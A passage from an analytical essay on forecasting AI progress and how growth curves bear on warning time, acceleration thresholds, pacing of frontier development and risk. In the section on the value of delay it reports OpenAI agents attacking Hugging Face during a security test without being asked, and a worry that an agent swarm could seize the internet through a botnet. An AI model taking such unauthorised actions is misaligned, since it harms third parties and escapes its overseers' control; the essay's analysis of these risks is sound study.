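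If AI caused 80% of the gain, METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's contribution between 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, a range that includes the low end of that estimate.

The February date is also weak because the team got it by discarding every simulated history that did not match METR's estimate, which left only histories that were rare in the model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date became later. If an event happens that had a 4% chance in the model, the model may be wrong. If a forecaster had given 10% weight to a rival model in which the same event had a 40% chance, the event would raise that weight to 53%. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had missed the acceleration but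 reached no firm conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks much of the update corrects an earlier failure to believe what the companies reported about themselves.

### Panels, platforms and surveys

Expert panels have underestimated progress on some benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published the Mythos result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

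The experts' answers imply a doubling time of about seven months for the rest of 2026. At that pace, the 80% horizon would go from 3.4 to eight hours by about September 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. The two medians may come from different experts, but together they imply a marked slowdown that the survey's headline figures don't show.

Forecasters do not always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 81%. But respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

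The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to roughly 2057, judging by the experts' answer of a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens this century.

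On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median forecast date for the first general AI system was several decades away in 2020 and had moved to the early 2030s by the end of 2024. To qualify, the system must pass several tests, including assembling a model car from instructions. A companion question about "weakly general" AI has no robotics test, and forecasters expect that system several years earlier. The participants change over time, so shifts in the median partly reflect who is forecasting.

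The wording of a question can change a forecast even more. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation that well until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is much larger than most of the yearly forecast changes that make news. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability for a given year than when asked for the year for a given probability.

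### Wrong growth rate or wrong milestone

A forecast can be wrong about how fast a quantity grows or about what happens when it reaches a given level. Cotra's 2020 forecast was wrong in the first way, because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. Her assumption came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, according to a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Her lifetime anchor was wrong in the second way, because developers passed its level of compute without getting AI with an adult's abilities.

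Time horizons are especially prone to the second kind of error. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. It expects the 90% horizon on the same tasks to be only hours or days. If a forecaster set the threshold for an automated coder at a horizon of ten years, AI could therefore pass it while companies still needed programmers.

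Comparing forecasts of similar milestones helps isolate disagreements about growth. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The median expert on the panel gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by 2039, if it arrives this century. The panel's definition of AGI is no more demanding than Lifland and colleagues' milestone, so the definitions cannot explain the gap. Some of it comes from timing, because the panel answered six months before METR's assessment, and some from the wait for panelists to agree. Most of the rest must be a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

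### Observations that would separate the models

The obvious test is whether doubling times keep shrinking, but it is slow. The table starts from a doubling time of four months.

| Growth model | Growth after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 10 times | 415 times |
| Constant doublings | 8 times | 64 times |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 7 times | 30 times |

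METR's error bars are too wide for one year of data to distinguish the three curves. Two years of data could separate the accelerating curve from the other two, if METR has tasks long enough to measure it. Two years from November 2026 is late 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research before then.

Other evidence could arrive sooner:

| Observation | What it would help to distinguish | When |
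|---|---|---|
| Whether AI matches Anthropic's description of "powerful AI" | The fastest company forecast from all others | Early 2027 |
| A second measurement of how much AI speeds up a company's progress | A strengthening feedback loop from a one-time jump | Spring 2027, if a company allows it |
| OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks | Gains in real work from gains on benchmarks | About May 2027, if OpenAI keeps to its seven-month interval |
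| Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher | The November forecasts from slower ones | By January 2028 |
| Spending on chips and the size of the largest training runs | Steady growth from a slowdown in supply | Every quarter, most usefully from 2028 to 2030 |

The second measurement would be the most informative. The November calculations use a speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, so the gain above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. Another six months at that rate would bring the speed-up to about 3.5, while a reading still near 1.7 would suggest that the jump had ended. The difference would show even with METR's wide interval, but the result would persuade more people if Anthropic published the evidence it redacted.

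Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be the first to reach its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates it so that observers can judge whether it came true, and calls that outcome unlikely. If the prediction fails, that would be evidence against the early 2027 date but little evidence against forecasts of late 2027 or 2028.

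According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed and published another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is how poorly a model predicts text, and here it is measured before any further training. If it improved steadily while time horizons rose suddenly, that would suggest post-training caused the rise, and so the acceleration might be temporary.

If 2029 passed without advanced AI, the fastest model in the three-model mixture would be ruled out, leaving the exponential model with a weight of 71% and the plateau model with 29%. The median would still be 2034, and until then only the growth rate could show which of the two remaining models was right.

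## How the growth model changes estimates of risk

The growth model affects estimates of risk mainly by changing how much time people are expected to have for a response between a warning sign, if AI shows one, and the point when AI becomes dangerous. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what AI systems do, who controls them and how people use that time.

### Warning time

Suppose an AI system shows a warning sign five doublings of capability before it would become dangerous, and the first of those doublings takes six months. If each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the warning time in months is 6 × (1 − q⁵)/(1 − q), or 30 if q is 1.

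| Length of each doubling compared with the last (q) | Warning time | Length of the final doubling | Time left if people recognize the sign two doublings late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 1.4 months | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 12 months | 31 months |

A government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law could wait until six months after the sign appears to start if doubling times stay constant, and almost 21 months if they lengthen. If they shorten, it would have to start seven months before the sign appears.

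The factor 0.7 comes from the *AI 2027* model, and 1.2 from the median case of the AI Futures Model. Both describe how research speed grows once AI does all the research, in a simplified calculation that holds hardware fixed. The example uses them only to show how much the shape of growth matters.

### How fast a takeoff could be

The AI Futures Model produces a wide range of takeoffs. In 38% of its simulations, successive doublings get shorter even if only AI's research judgment improves. In 17%, they shorten at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. The full simulation also includes growing compute and better coding, so takeoff is faster than improvements in research judgment alone would imply. In the slowest simulations, the feedback loop dies out and further progress requires more chips.

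With Eli Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland used his judgment to raise these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and because researchers could switch to work that needs less compute.

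Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the model. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share in all simulations. One reason is that some settings strengthen AI's help with research both before and after full automation. The other is that the forecasters assumed AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research judgment. If they are right, anyone who moves their forecast of arrival earlier should also expect a faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo is unsure about the link, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power available.

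A gradual takeoff can still be fast. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, points out that if AI speeds up research a little at first and then more and more, it will reach each level of capability earlier than AI that contributes nothing until a sudden breakthrough. People would still get more warning signs in the gradual case.

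### A safety threshold based on acceleration

Anthropic has written a growth assumption into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, a 2025 version called for more protection if a model could replace an entry-level researcher or speed up AI development too much. Anthropic later set the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

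It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model), the company estimated at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. Its estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report that the threshold had already been crossed, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

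The 95% interval around METR's figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which implies roughly a 40% chance that the pace on this index has doubled. This estimate excludes errors in the index itself. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement of 5 November in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of where the company stands against its policy.

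The protection such a threshold gives varies greatly with the growth curve. In the warning-time example with a factor of 0.7, the first two doublings take ten months. By then the pace has doubled, and the dangerous capability is about six and a half months away. If the company takes six months to confirm that the change is sustained, it has about two weeks left. With constant doublings the pace never changes, so AI becomes dangerous without crossing the threshold. A company therefore also needs thresholds for what its models can do. Anthropic has some, including one for help with chemical and biological weapons.

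METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the report's argument about automated research did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also found that the report relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

Crossing the threshold also has a limited effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi interprets the current policy as a plan that the company can change at any time, and considers regular risk reports and sign-off by senior management and the board its most important parts. The reports appear every three to six months. On the accelerating curve, the last three doublings together take about six months, so they could all fall between two reports.

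### Official scenarios to 2030

Government advisers have avoided choosing a single growth curve. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

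These ranges reflect the limits of the data, but nobody can calculate a risk from them without giving each scenario a probability. They are more useful for testing policies. For example, a law that takes two years to prepare might work in the first three OECD scenarios but come too late in the fourth. Preparing it early has drawbacks in every scenario, so the decision depends on how those drawbacks compare with the harm of being late.

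### The value of delay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had asked them to attack it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the relevant problems, but that developers would learn a great deal from studying today's models.

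In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The table applies several kinds of delay to the warning-time example. It assumes that each doubling comes from one new model and that all progress stops during a wait. The second assumption overstates the effect of waiting, because people and older models would keep working.

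| Measure | Doublings at 0.7 | Constant doublings | Doublings at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 14-day wait for each model | 19 months | 32 months | 47 months |
| 90-day wait for each model | 31 months | 45 months | 59 months |
| A single one-year halt | 29 months | 42 months | 57 months |
| Half the pace throughout | 33 months | 60 months | 89 months |

Halving the pace adds the least time on the accelerating curve, where people need it most. A fixed wait adds the same amount on every curve and sets a minimum time between models. If each model brings at most one doubling, a 90-day wait prevents more than about four doublings a year. Growth could still be very fast, but it could no longer be hyperbolic. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 doublings a year, which is hardly a limit. Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies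 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposing that six more model generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add a total of 12 weeks.

The timing of the delay also matters. If safety researchers learn most from models just short of the dangerous level, a one-year halt before the final doubling would help more than one at the start. The later halt would multiply their time with those models by about nine on the accelerating curve, three with constant doublings and two on the slowing curve. But on the accelerating curve, developers would have about six weeks to recognize that point and stop.

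A freeze on training compute would delay AI in proportion to how far away it is. At the recent rates of fourfold growth in training compute and 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, freezing training compute would make a given rise in effective compute take about 2.1 times as long. AI that was five years away would arrive in about ten and a half. The delay would be longer if better algorithms also need more compute, and shorter if AI takes over the research. If companies kept buying chips during the freeze, they could recover much of the lost time once it ended.

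The biggest disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" through a verified slowdown by the US and China. Growth curves can't show how long this research will take, but if it takes ten years, a two-year delay is too short on all three curves.

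### How much risk growth is worth

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should use a technology that raises consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of human extinction. After T years, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

where c₀ is starting consumption and u is the welfare that a person gets from a given level of consumption. Society should stop when

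u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Studies of what Americans pay to avoid fatal accidents put it at about six. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right side is ten, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

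| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

People with the same forecasts of growth and danger can therefore disagree widely about what to do. If γ is 2, even a life with infinite consumption would be worth only a sixth more than life today, so it would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most about 14%. If γ is 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certainty.

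Longer lives affect how much risk people should accept more than wealth does. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also reduces ordinary mortality, because they would then be weighing lives lost against lives saved. This matters for Amodei's case for building AI at all, which includes the claim that it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Giving more weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent lowers the acceptable risk.

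The model is also sensitive to whether risk depends on the time that passes or the progress made. Suppose γ is 2 and growth triples to 30%. If the yearly risk stays at 1%, society should continue for about five years and end up 4.4 times as rich, at a total risk of 4.8%. If each step of progress carries the same risk as before, the yearly risk also triples, and society should stop after a year and a half, with the same wealth and total risk as in the table.

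Delay brings no benefit in this simple version, because δ never falls, however long people study the technology. Amodei's argument depends on δ falling with study. Ruan cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best when harms are uncertain and fall partly on people other than the companies that cause them.

### Whether resource limits make AI safe

A shortage of power or chips would keep AI from ever becoming dangerous only if it took effect before AI reached the dangerous level, lasted, and constrained capability as well as compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that chips, power grids and bandwidth may now hold back progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. But METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next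 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

Better algorithms can also raise capability on fixed hardware, and the attack on Hugging Face required no further growth. A resource shortage is better seen as a possible delay. It might extend the warning from 17 months to 30, which helps only if people use the extra time.

### Whether fast growth makes catastrophe likely

Fast growth makes catastrophe likely only under further assumptions about how AI behaves and how well people can control it. AI that speeds up capabilities research could also speed up work on safety and defenses against cyberattacks. Fast growth is most dangerous if that work falls behind, capable systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and nobody stops them in time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes and disputes Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

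People can disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is or about how dangerous it would be. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 30% probability and would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, compared with 5% otherwise. The total risk is then 9.5%. Doubling the probability of a fast takeoff to 60% raises the total to 14%. Keeping the probability at 30% but raising the risk in a fast takeoff to 60% raises the total to 21.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on the growth forecast and still give very different estimates of the risk.

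### Present harms

Some researchers think that long-range scenarios draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In a 2023 reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues pointed to exploited workers, data taken without consent, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds hides companies' responsibility for these harms. The psychologist Gary Marcus was similarly suspicious of Anthropic's call for a slowdown in June 2026, describing it as "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's stock market listing.

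These harms occur under every growth model, even one in which AI progress levels off tomorrow, so they deserve most of the attention of anyone who expects a plateau.

The usual reply is that concern about existential risk does not have to reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't show whether regulators with small staffs neglect one problem to work on the other.

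Some measures help with both present harms and runaway self-improvement. Amodei says that delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Those fixes protect against ordinary hackers now, whether or not growth accelerates. Other measures compete for staff time. An inspector who checks for runaway self-improvement cannot spend the same hours on biased hiring software, so the choice depends partly on how soon runaway self-improvement would arrive under each growth curve.
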